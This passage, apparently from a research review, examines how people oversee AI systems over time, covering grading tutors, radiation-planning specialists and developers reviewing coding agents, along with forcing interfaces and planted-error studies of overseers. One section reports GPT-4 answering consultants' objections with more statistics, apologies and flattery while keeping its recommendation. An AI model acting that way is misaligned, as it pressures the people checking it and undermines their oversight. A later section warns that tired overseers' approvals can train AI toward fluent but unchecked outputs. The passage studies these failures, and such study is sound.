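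According to *Humanizing Machines* (2025), avatars and similar cues work well when they match the system's abilities, the stakes of the task and users' cultural expectations, but backfire when they suggest an understanding that the system lacks. By this standard, a penguin avatar is safer than a human name and face, because a penguin doesn't suggest that the system understands programming.

But the penguin in the prototype reacts to good answers, and in practice the AI would probably rate the answers. A tutor who saw the penguin dance would learn the AI's rating before reading the answer, and the dance may be as hard to ignore as the red bar that misled the nurses. The penguin would do less harm if it danced when the tutor had checked five of the required marks, whatever the tutor decided.

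Faas and colleagues also warn that people might become emotionally attached to a human-like AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, treats this separately from accepting wrong outputs. Emotional reliance has no threshold as clear as accepting a wrong output, so the study looks for conversations where it has become compulsive, exclusive or harmful to the person's autonomy. Tutors who use a grading tool a few times a term seem unlikely to reach that point, and misplaced trust is the more immediate concern.

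### Discussing an output with the AI

The AI doesn't need a name or a face for tutors to question a mark. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a system for discussing university applications in this way. The user first states how much each part of an application, such as the grade average, raises or lowers the chance of admission. The system then shows its own estimates and invites the user to discuss the differences. A language model conducts the conversation, but it takes its facts from a separate prediction model and that model's data.

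The AI's estimate can also change during the discussion:

New estimate = [(1 − U) × A + S × H] / (1 − U + S)

A is the AI's estimate and H is the person's. U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades lower the chance of admission by 10 percentage points, while the person thinks they raise it by 5. If the uncertainty and the argument's strength are both 0.5, the two estimates have equal weight and the new estimate is −2.5. If the argument's strength is only 0.1, the new estimate is −7.5.

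The language model scores the tutor's argument on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic. A tutor who argues well for a wrong mark could therefore move such a system's estimate away from the right one. Some participants thought the AI changed its estimates too much, and 13 of the 48 who used it were unsure how or why it changed them.

Ma and colleagues compared the discussions with an ordinary recommendation and explanation, which participants saw after making their own prediction. A third group decided without AI. The 153 participants had all been admitted to graduate programs themselves, and each judged four difficult applications.

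| Result | Discussion | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Wrong AI predictions that people followed | 47% | 65% |
| Correct AI predictions that people rejected | 32% | 29% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The discussions reduced overreliance, and the small increase in rejected correct predictions was not significant. They also helped some participants find a bias in the prediction model, which favored American applicants over Asian ones. Of the 48 participants, 15 noticed the bias, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter.

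However, people who discussed the applications were less satisfied and not significantly more accurate than people who decided alone, who took a median of 23 seconds. The AI was right only half the time, so participants lost little by distrusting it. Ma and colleagues caution that the benefit may not hold for a more accurate AI. Participants also had to state an opinion on every part of the application, and that requirement may explain much of the benefit, because the experiment didn't test it separately from the conversation.

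Other conversations have had the opposite effect. He and Aishwarya (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared presenting explanations in a dashboard with providing them through a conversational assistant. The assistant improved people's understanding of the AI and increased their trust, but people relied too much on the AI with either interface. Overreliance was worse when a large language model powered the conversation.

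He and Aishwarya suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) explains that people who receive explanations can overestimate how well they understand a model, and that fluent language may strengthen this impression. A tutor who has received clear answers to five questions may feel that they have checked the mark, even if they have never compared the student's answer with the sample solution.

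Objecting to an AI's answer may not help. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which clothing brand a fictitious company should invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, its replies gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, the replies added apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

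The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer. Newer models may respond differently to criticism, and if the case has no correct answer, a model that defends its recommendation isn't necessarily misleading anyone. But a model that changes its answer after every objection would be no better for oversight, because the tutor could get it to change correct marks.

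The order of events may explain part of the difference between these studies. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people had committed to detailed opinions before they saw the AI's, so the discussion started from a specific disagreement. The consultants were questioning a recommendation the AI had already made. No experiment here tests this difference on its own, but the comparison suggests that tutors should enter their own mark and a short reason before they open a discussion.

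Tutors could discuss only a few answers with the AI. At 236 seconds each, about five discussions would fill a tutor's 20 minutes. The interface could offer these discussions for borderline exams. If the tutor and the AI still disagree after one or two exchanges, the interface could send the answer to another tutor, who would mark it without seeing the AI's mark or the conversation.

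## Oversight work over months in teaching, medicine and software

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few minutes to a few hours. People who oversee an AI at work do it for months or years, long enough to become bored, find shortcuts or lose a skill they no longer practice. Faas and colleagues therefore spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course as they oversaw an AI learning assistant.

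The course's 159 students used the assistant every week to work through exercises in a chat. Each tutor taught a weekly class, graded exercises and had to review at least five chats a week, with the students' names hidden, and write down how the assistant should have behaved. The students had already read the assistant's answers by then, so the feedback could only improve later chats, which makes this asynchronous oversight in Baum and Laux's terms.

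The feedback also had few chances to improve later chats, because it led to only one revision of the assistant during the study. The lecturer wanted to know how good the feedback was before letting it affect students.

One researcher listened to the twelve weekly staff meetings without joining the discussion. The tutors completed four questionnaires and attended two one-hour workshops, after six and twelve weeks, where they wrote down their experiences and sorted them in groups of four. None of the researchers helped run the course, which probably made it easier for tutors to complain about the task.

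### Six weeks of reading chats

At the first workshop, tutors found the workload manageable but the reading "tiring" and "boring". One said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job is to help students. But another described reporting the assistant's mistakes as "a dopamine hit", and a third used the chats to reflect on how they helped their own students.

Seven of the eight tutors were unsure whether their feedback had any effect. They also didn't know exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave. For example, one tutor might want it to give a stuck student a small hint, and another might want it to explain the next step. One tutor said that without an agreed answer, feedback felt "like giving an opinion".

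Practice did not make most of the tutors feel more competent. Only one tutor's ratings of mastery rose between the fifth and ninth weeks. Tutors also mentioned the oversight task less often in the weekly meetings as the course went on.

### Six changes to the interface

In week 9, Faas and colleagues introduced six changes based on the tutors' complaints and the twelve considerations from the co-design workshops.

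| Change | What it did | What it was meant to improve | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by criteria such as length | Stimulation, autonomy, tolerability | Seven tutors valued the control, but the task remained repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat and a comment for all tutors to see | Contact with colleagues | Five tutors valued the contact |
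| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Mastery | Tutors valued the comments but wanted them more often |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Autonomy, tolerability | Tutors said little about it, but one used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Let tutors write to a student about a misunderstanding or an AI mistake | Contact with students | Tutors used it mainly to correct specific problems |
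| Revision of the assistant | Turned recurring points in the tutors' feedback into new instructions for the AI | Stimulation, mastery | Tutors valued seeing a change but wanted changes to continue |

The filter was one of the most popular changes, although a chat's length is a poor indicator of whether the assistant made a mistake in it.

Peer sharing was also popular, and one tutor said it created "a sense of community". The tutors already sent each other anonymized chats through private channels. The new page made this easier and moved it to a place where the university could set rules about students' privacy. One tutor used the page to share "any funny thing or any crazy thing", much as the programmers in the co-design workshops had planned to use their Board of Shame.

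The messages did little to bring tutors closer to students, who were anonymous and could not reply. One tutor used the message box to give the AI feedback on a single answer, because the normal form covered the whole chat. This misuse suggested that tutors needed a way to comment on individual answers.

The revision mainly instructed the assistant to keep its explanations of context short and to reveal less in its hints. At least one tutor noticed the difference. After the revision, tutors understood more clearly that they were doing the task to improve the assistant for future students.

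For the next version, Faas and colleagues plan to extend the filter and peer sharing, and to provide comments and revisions more often. They would drop the other two features because the tutors preferred having a few features they would use often.

### Ratings that conflict with the discussions

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery higher, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. But in the second workshop, all eight still worried that they couldn't tell whether their feedback made a difference.

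The wording of the questionnaire may explain this. Its three statements about mastery covered whether the task showed tutors how well they were performing, whether colleagues or the course team gave them feedback, and whether they had clear goals. The feedback inbox directly improved the second of these. None of the statements was about whether the tutors' work changed the assistant, so tutors could report more mastery and still doubt their impact.

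Peer sharing produced the opposite conflict. Tutors praised it, but all except one rated the oversight task as equally or less relational afterward. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made tutors more aware of how much was missing. This is possible, but the wording of the questionnaire is again a simpler explanation. One of its two statements about relationships was that the results of the work significantly affect other people's lives. Tutors who doubted their impact had little reason to agree with that. The other was about getting to know people, and tutors who already met every week wouldn't get to know anyone new by sharing chats, even if they enjoyed it.

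Ratings of stimulation are similarly hard to interpret. Tutors called oversight boring, but the questionnaires showed no clear difference in stimulation between oversight and tutoring as a whole. One questionnaire statement used to measure stimulation was that the work involves problems with no obvious correct answer. The lack of an agreed standard could have raised the stimulation score, even though tutors disliked it. Ratings varied more after the changes, so the new interface may have made the task more interesting for only some tutors.

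Tutors also rated the task as somewhat less tolerable over time, even though they talked less about the workload in the second workshop. They were students themselves, and their courses may have become more demanding toward the end of the semester.

With only eight tutors, the ratings cannot support statistical conclusions. The tutors used the new interface for about three weeks, so some of their enthusiasm may have come from its novelty. Faas and colleagues introduced all six changes together, so the ratings do not show which change helped. No control group kept the old interface, so the ratings might have risen anyway. The workshops provide better evidence on individual features, because tutors could explain how they had used them. Neither the ratings nor the workshops show whether tutors gave better feedback or noticed more of the assistant's mistakes.

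### A missing standard and a missing link

Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface could not solve two of the tutors' problems. The first was that tutors lacked a standard of good behavior for the assistant. In the second workshop, one tutor described seeing a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. Tutors wanted common guidance, partly to make the outcome fair.

Explaining the goal better in the interface would not have been enough, because nobody had decided what the goal was. An interface can display a standard, show tutors where they disagree with colleagues and give them somewhere to discuss it, but someone responsible for the course still has to choose the standard.

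Designers can't avoid this choice by collecting more feedback. Suppose five tutors want the assistant to give hints and three want it to explain the next step. If the designers program it to follow the majority, they have decided that the majority should set the teaching policy. If they don't combine the opinions, the result depends on which tutor reads a chat. The university also can't measure how many errors tutors miss until it decides what counts as an error.

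The other problem was that nothing linked the tutors' feedback to changes. An impact display can report that a tutor's comment led to a revision only if somebody uses the comment to make one. Faas and colleagues therefore call the missing sense of impact a problem with the oversight itself. The tutors had very little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

The two problems may also reinforce each other. The lecturer had good reason not to change the assistant after every comment, since contradictory feedback could have made it worse. But until someone resolves the contradictions, little of the feedback is safe to use. A course team could start by settling the most common disagreements, then test a revision on old chats and tell the tutors what changed.

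More contact with students would make the work more personal for tutors but could reduce the students' privacy. Students had agreed that tutors could read their chats for quality control, but a tutor who replies to them or discusses their chats learns more about them as individuals.

### A year of planning radiation treatment with AI

The tutors still taught statistics every week, so overseeing the assistant did not replace their main work. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied a case where AI took over part of the experts' main work. Before cancer patients receive radiation, specialists plan a dose that should destroy the tumor while sparing as much healthy tissue as possible. At a North American hospital group with five sites, a commercial AI system began producing initial plans for the specialists to review and adjust.

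The researchers followed the system's first year of routine use. They conducted 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which specialists thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants were 15 physicians, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, who create the treatment plans.

The system was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning was 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. But some specialists soon noticed that they were working differently. One dosimetrist, who used to produce three or four plans by hand, now often stopped after one or two because the AI's plan looked "good enough". A senior physician, who used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a plan in a complex case, said, "My intuition is rusting," and had that feeling less often.

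By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. The researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. One physicist also sometimes doubted their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI.

This is the most direct evidence of skill loss among the long-term studies here, but it is weak. Ehsan and colleagues do not report how long the manual plans took before and after, and there was no comparison group without AI. Specialists who worried about losing their skills may also have been quicker to notice when they worked slowly. But the researchers cite a study in which endoscopists became worse at working without AI, so the concern is not based only on one hospital group's impressions.

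It also matters which skill declines. Slower manual planning by dosimetrists would be a problem mainly when the AI is unavailable, but a decline in physicians' ability to notice bad plans would be a problem every day, because noticing them is the purpose of their oversight. The physician's remark about intuition suggests such a decline, but the study did not test for it. The plans remained within acceptable limits, and the researchers saw no errors caused by the dosimetrist's reduced thoroughness.

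Experience seemed to protect some specialists. One senior physician ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy because the system didn't account for the patient's circumstances. Less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure even in complex cases. They may also have less skill to preserve if they started using the AI before fully learning to plan without it.

### Seeing why colleagues disagreed with the AI

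When specialists raised these concerns, Ehsan and colleagues added a display showing who had made which decisions in earlier cases, when, and why. A note could explain that a foreign patient's visa had limited the choice of treatment, a constraint the AI had no information about. Specialists said the display helped them judge when to rely on the AI, and that seeing colleagues override it made them question their own quick approvals. One enjoyed watching colleagues fix the AI's mistakes because "it also reassures me that I am still needed."

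This resembles the tutors' peer sharing but puts more emphasis on the reasons for a decision. Ehsan and colleagues report that the specialists were used to challenging each other, which made them less likely to simply follow a colleague.

The researchers had made the records available only to clinicians, not to management, to protect the specialists from surveillance. But one team chose to use the records as evidence against a planned staff reduction. In a later workshop, a dosimetrist described every documented disagreement with the AI as part of "a case file for my own necessity".

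Like a counter of corrections, records that protect jobs give specialists a reason to disagree with the AI more often, so the records are a less reliable measure of how often it is wrong. They may well have revealed real failures, though, and people understandably want to show why their work is needed.

### Developers who review code they did not write

Programmers also have trouble judging work they used to do themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a programming task. They interviewed each developer once, for about an hour, so the study describes experienced users but not how they changed over time. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

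These developers found unfamiliar code harder to review than their own. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding an agent's code just to change the font size. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

Four shortcuts made this manageable:

- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done good work.
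- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to more information than anyone could read. Some are more defensible than others. If a developer has carefully checked the tests, a passing result is real evidence, though only about what the tests cover. Trusting an agent because one doesn't understand the code is much riskier, since errors are then hardest to notice. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

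The developers took shortcuts selectively. One read every line when other people's software depended on the code, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. They did much of their oversight before the agent started, by writing instructions, blocking dangerous actions, agreeing on a plan and dividing the work into small parts. They rarely watched an agent work, probably because the small tasks finished quickly.

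This preparation may be one reason overseeing an agent can be more interesting than reading finished chats. Someone who designs the solution and then checks the result still uses programming skills. The tutors saw the assistant's work only at the end and had no regular influence on how it began.

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, compared a coding agent with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code but leaves most of the steps to the programmer. The study was a controlled experiment with 90 minutes of programming, so it did not follow work over months. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot regularly but had never used an agent. They solved 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot, but the total with the agent was 27.9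 minutes when its working time was included.

The agent also reduced mental effort, but 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better. The overall difference in understanding was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from unfamiliarity with agents. One participant said that correcting Copilot's bad code helped them understand the changes. If this is true more generally, people using a better AI have fewer chances to learn about the code by correcting mistakes. Agents have improved considerably since the experiment in spring 2025, so the success rates are out of date, but more capable agents can produce more code that nobody has read closely.

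### Approvals that rise over time

To see whether people check less carefully as they gain experience, researchers need to follow the same reviewers over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects, across 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

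Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation: people inspect less after many good experiences. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to write fewer comments. However, better code would also raise approval rates and leave reviewers with fewer problems to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and reviewers who also used the agents may have learned to give them better instructions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. To separate the explanations, they would need to know whether the changes that reviewers approved later in the study contained more faults.

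The typical time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code may have waited longer in a growing queue, so the increase does not show that people spent longer reading. An organization that measures attention by how long a review takes should therefore record when the reviewer opens the code.

### Satisfied with the tool, less so with the work

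Saving time did not reliably make the work more satisfying. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants completed more tasks with the agent than with Copilot, but their satisfaction with the two did not clearly differ, and they tended to prefer Copilot for future work. One participant was "just kind of sitting there" while the agent ran.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, found a similar contrast over a longer period. They surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. The engineers consistently felt that AI made them more productive, but their experience of the work worsened, especially the mental effort it took and their ability to concentrate without interruption. Most said they spent less time writing code. Directing, evaluating and correcting the AI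 had become a separate form of work.

A survey in *Evolving with AI* (2026) had more positive results, with 71% of developers satisfied or very satisfied with AI coding tools and only 11.3% dissatisfied. But people can like a tool that helps them finish more work and still enjoy the work less. The results of both surveys also depend on who took part. Vella and Blincoe included only engineers who were using AI assistants at the time, which left out anyone who had stopped using them.

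The radiation specialists' satisfaction was closely tied to their profession. They liked the efficiency, but some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or mere approvers of decisions. Ehsan and colleagues write that the specialists were less afraid of losing their jobs than of being left with less meaningful ones. The tutor who said that overseeing the assistant "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor" made a milder version of the same complaint.

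### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* combines many of these problems into one argument and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer." As an AI does more of a task, people practice it less and know less about what is happening. They become less able to recognize mistakes and more likely to approve outputs without much thought.

It adds that poor oversight can make the AI worse, because developers may use people's approvals to train a system or measure its success. For example, if tired tutors approved fluent explanations without checking them, a developer might train the assistant to write more fluent explanations. These would be easier to approve but not necessarily more correct, and later tutors would find the assistant's mistakes harder to notice.

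This loop is plausible, but the position paper presents no new data, and its claim about the overseer is broader than the evidence from these workplaces. The dosimetrists became slower because the hospital divided the work in a way that left them planning less by hand. A hospital could have them oversee the AI and still practice. Some tutors said they learned from reading the chats, although they also kept teaching. The studies support the narrower claim that experts may lose skills if oversight replaces the work that maintained those skills.

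The sources are also less independent than they look, because Samir Passi co-authored this paper, the radiation study and the developer interview study. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between three separate research groups would be, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

The paper argues against the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, on the grounds that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent through many steps and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The other studies partly support both views. Several weeks of practice did not make the tutors feel more competent, but the developers had learned to plan with their agents and divide tasks in ways that made the results easier to check.

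According to the paper, better tools would help but not solve the problem, because no interface can fully prevent fatigue in long sessions or make up for missing expertise. Better tools also could not have shown the tutors what standard to apply.

The paper also recommends that overseers not benefit from approving an output. The tutors had little to gain by approving a bad chat. Developers often oversee an agent that is doing their own work, so every problem they find delays them. This could explain some of their shortcuts, even if they are neither bored nor tired. For important code, a second developer with no deadline for that task could do the final review.

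### What recurs across occupations

The most consistent problem is that experts became more distant from the work. Tutors read conversations they had not taken part in, radiation specialists developed fewer plans of their own, and programmers reviewed code they had not written. As a result, some found the work less satisfying and others found the outputs harder to judge. There are also signs that people in medicine and software checked less thoroughly, though it is unclear how much of this was a reasonable response to a good system.

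The tutors doubted their impact much more than the developers and specialists did. A developer can run the corrected code, and a specialist can change a plan before treatment begins, but the tutors' feedback went into a process that produced one revision in three months. This suggests that the doubt comes from slow, indirect intervention rather than from oversight itself, and that others who review an AI's logs after the fact are likely to feel it too.

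The missing standard is also less of a problem in some jobs than in others. Several radiation plans can be acceptable for the same patient, but the specialists had professional guidelines and could read their colleagues' reasons. Programmers can write some of their requirements as tests. The tutors had no guidelines or tests, and they couldn't read colleagues' reasons.

In both teaching and medicine, people valued seeing how colleagues dealt with the AI, and they found their own ways to do this before anyone designed an interface for it. The tutors used private channels. One group of radiation specialists held a weekly bet in which everyone predicted the AI's output and the closest guess won a free coffee. The bet is a good exercise because people have to think about the case before they see the AI's answer, and they also learn how the AI behaves.

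Another specialist made at least one plan a week without AI to stay in practice. When a colleague proposed time for this in a workshop, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But occasional practice doesn't have to take up much of the time saved. Suppose a plan takes 4 hours by hand and 15% less with AI, which is 3.4 hours. A dosimetrist who makes ten plans saves 6 hours by using AI for all of them and 5.4 hours by making one of them by hand. Practice takes longer if the dosimetrist has already become slow, which is a reason to start early. Ehsan and colleagues did not test how much practice is enough, so a hospital would have to check periodically whether its specialists can still make a good plan and recognize a bad one without help.

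## Whether engaged experts catch more errors

In their study of tutors, Faas and colleagues write that the effectiveness of oversight is "not separable from the quality of the work". Neither that study nor the grading workshops measured how many of the AI's mistakes people caught, so neither tested this claim.

It is reasonable to expect engaged experts to catch more errors. As Faas and colleagues explain in the drone paper, motivation affects what people choose to do, how hard they try and how long they keep trying, and an overseer who has stopped reading won't find anything. But effort helps only if the overseer can recognize a mistake, and the nurses in the patient-monitoring experiment apparently couldn't always do so. The drone overseers who felt more autonomous decided more accurately when they had a real choice, but deciding well may have made them feel more autonomous.

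### Missing an error and letting it pass

An overseer can fail to notice an error, or suspect one and decide not to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate the two. Benk and Miller's formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion, or threshold (c), apply here too. H is now the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that they flag.

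In this invented example, three tutors each receive 100 marks, of which 10 are wrong. The third tutor has the same judgment as the first but opens only half of the marks, so the numbers in that tutor's row are averages.

| Tutor | Wrong marks flagged (of 10) | Correct marks flagged (of 90) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects readily | 7 | 9 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Objects reluctantly | 4 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.13 |
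| Objects readily, but skips half | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.26 | 1.02 |

The reluctant tutor tells right from wrong almost as well as the first tutor but catches three fewer errors. Disengagement could make a tutor reluctant in this way, since changing a mark takes effort and leaving it alone takes none. A disengaged tutor could also skip some marks without reading them, which lowers d′ and raises c even though the tutor's judgment is no worse. A simpler way to correct marks might help the reluctant tutor, while the tutor who skips may need fewer marks to read.

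The tutor who catches the most errors doesn't necessarily produce the best marks. Suppose tutors change every mark they flag, which always fixes a wrong mark and always spoils a correct one. The first tutor leaves 3 errors and adds 9, so 12 marks are wrong after the check, up from 10. The reluctant tutor leaves 6 and adds 2, so 8 are wrong. If tutors instead send flagged marks to a colleague who always decides correctly, the first tutor's check leaves 3 errors and the reluctant tutor's leaves 6, but the colleague has to look at 16 marks for the first tutor and only 6 for the reluctant one.

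The best threshold therefore depends on what happens after a flag and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Someone checking pills, for example, should object readily because, as *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out, a false alarm may cause only a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error.

Studies of engagement need to count both the errors tutors catch and the correct marks they wrongly change. An interface that makes tutors eager to contribute could leave them more willing to change marks without improving their judgment. They would then catch more errors but also wrongly change more correct marks, and a study that tested only planted errors would miss the second effect.

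Langer et al. extend the approach to unfair outputs. Someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell whether a flag is a hit or a false alarm. The statistics tutors' feedback had the same problem.

### Interfaces that make people think first

Research on cognitive forcing functions provides the clearest evidence that people's experience and their accuracy can diverge. These design features interrupt quick judgments so that people think before accepting an AI's output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

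Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and sometimes a confidence score. The others had to click a button, answer the question themselves, or wait 30 seconds before they saw the suggestion. The last three rows of the table are ratings from 1 to 5.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
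| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs made no difference to overall accuracy.

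Buçinca and her co-authors report that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is mixed. People did find the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in preference and trust were not significant, and the task seemed no harder to them. The better evidence is that participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. However, someone who catches an AI making mistakes has a reason to like it less, so the dislike may be a result of good checking.

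Wanting to use a system frequently is also different from finding the work worthwhile. Need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys mental effort, is a measure closer to engagement. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole decision right 2% of the time with the ordinary designs and 11% with the forcing designs. People low in it went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so the trait mattered only for the harder part of the task. These results suggest that forcing people to think works better if they enjoy thinking, but they don't show that an interface can make people enjoy it.

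A more recent experiment also found that people may not prefer what helps them most. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI presented a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, others answered what-if questions about how the result would change if the AI altered an important step, and a third group answered both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental load, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds brought no clear benefit and may have been worse than asking one.

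Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested a forcing design on 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, and it didn't help. Participants listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification first. The other half, who used the forcing design, gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they made it less accurate with each block of ten recordings, from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and then 0%.

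Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, those who answered first ended up agreeing with it almost half the time.

Lack of effort does not explain this well. In the group that judged on its own first, participants' initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they were still listening carefully. But they became less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants, three from each group, mentioned without prompting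 that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

The experiment was extreme, since a real AI's accuracy would rarely fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which may have confused people. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that experts who do the work will catch the errors, because these experts did the work and then gave up correct answers. They might have benefited more from a running count of how often they and the AI disagreed, which would have risen sharply and given them a reason to suspect the AI.

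### Experts who reviewed planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors experts catch by planting some in the material they review. Biro and co-authors did this with 20 primary care physicians, who reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the replies contained inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. For each one, 13 to 15 physicians failed to correct the error adequately, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports. Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty replies unedited.

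Although the 20 physicians caught the errors only 25% to 35% of the time, 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 75% considered them safe. In the SMART model, a lower workload makes a job more tolerable, but the physicians still missed most errors. The study didn't compare interfaces, so it can't show whether they would have caught more if the task had been harder or more interesting.

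Reviewers sometimes do much better. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common that the reviewers probably expected and looked for them, whereas most of the replies in the physicians' task were fine. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. This may also apply to AI comments on students' work, where the tutor has nothing on the screen to correct if the AI doesn't mention a serious mistake.

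In the largest experiment, which is also the closest to grading, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Each exercise had five answers and came with a list of which were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and others saw one, so it was 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether the mark supposedly came from a colleague or an algorithm.

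When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. In a regression, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference. So the teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is worrying because unfair fails were the errors that some workshop participants most wanted to prevent. It also suggests that the wish to protect students may not be enough to prevent them, although Goulas and colleagues didn't measure how strongly teachers felt it.

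An inability to spot errors is unlikely to explain the teachers' mistakes, since the list practically gave them the right mark. They may have been reluctant to overrule a mark that a colleague or an algorithm had already given. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the algorithm's effect on low marks to teachers who considered it able and responsible. But in both scenarios, teachers on average rated the algorithm less favorably than the human colleague, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a mark they had already chosen.

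Every teacher saw a wrong mark, so the experiment couldn't measure how often teachers change correct marks (the false alarm rate). Without that rate, it can't show whether teachers were less willing to change an algorithm's marks, correct or not, or were worse at recognizing its errors.

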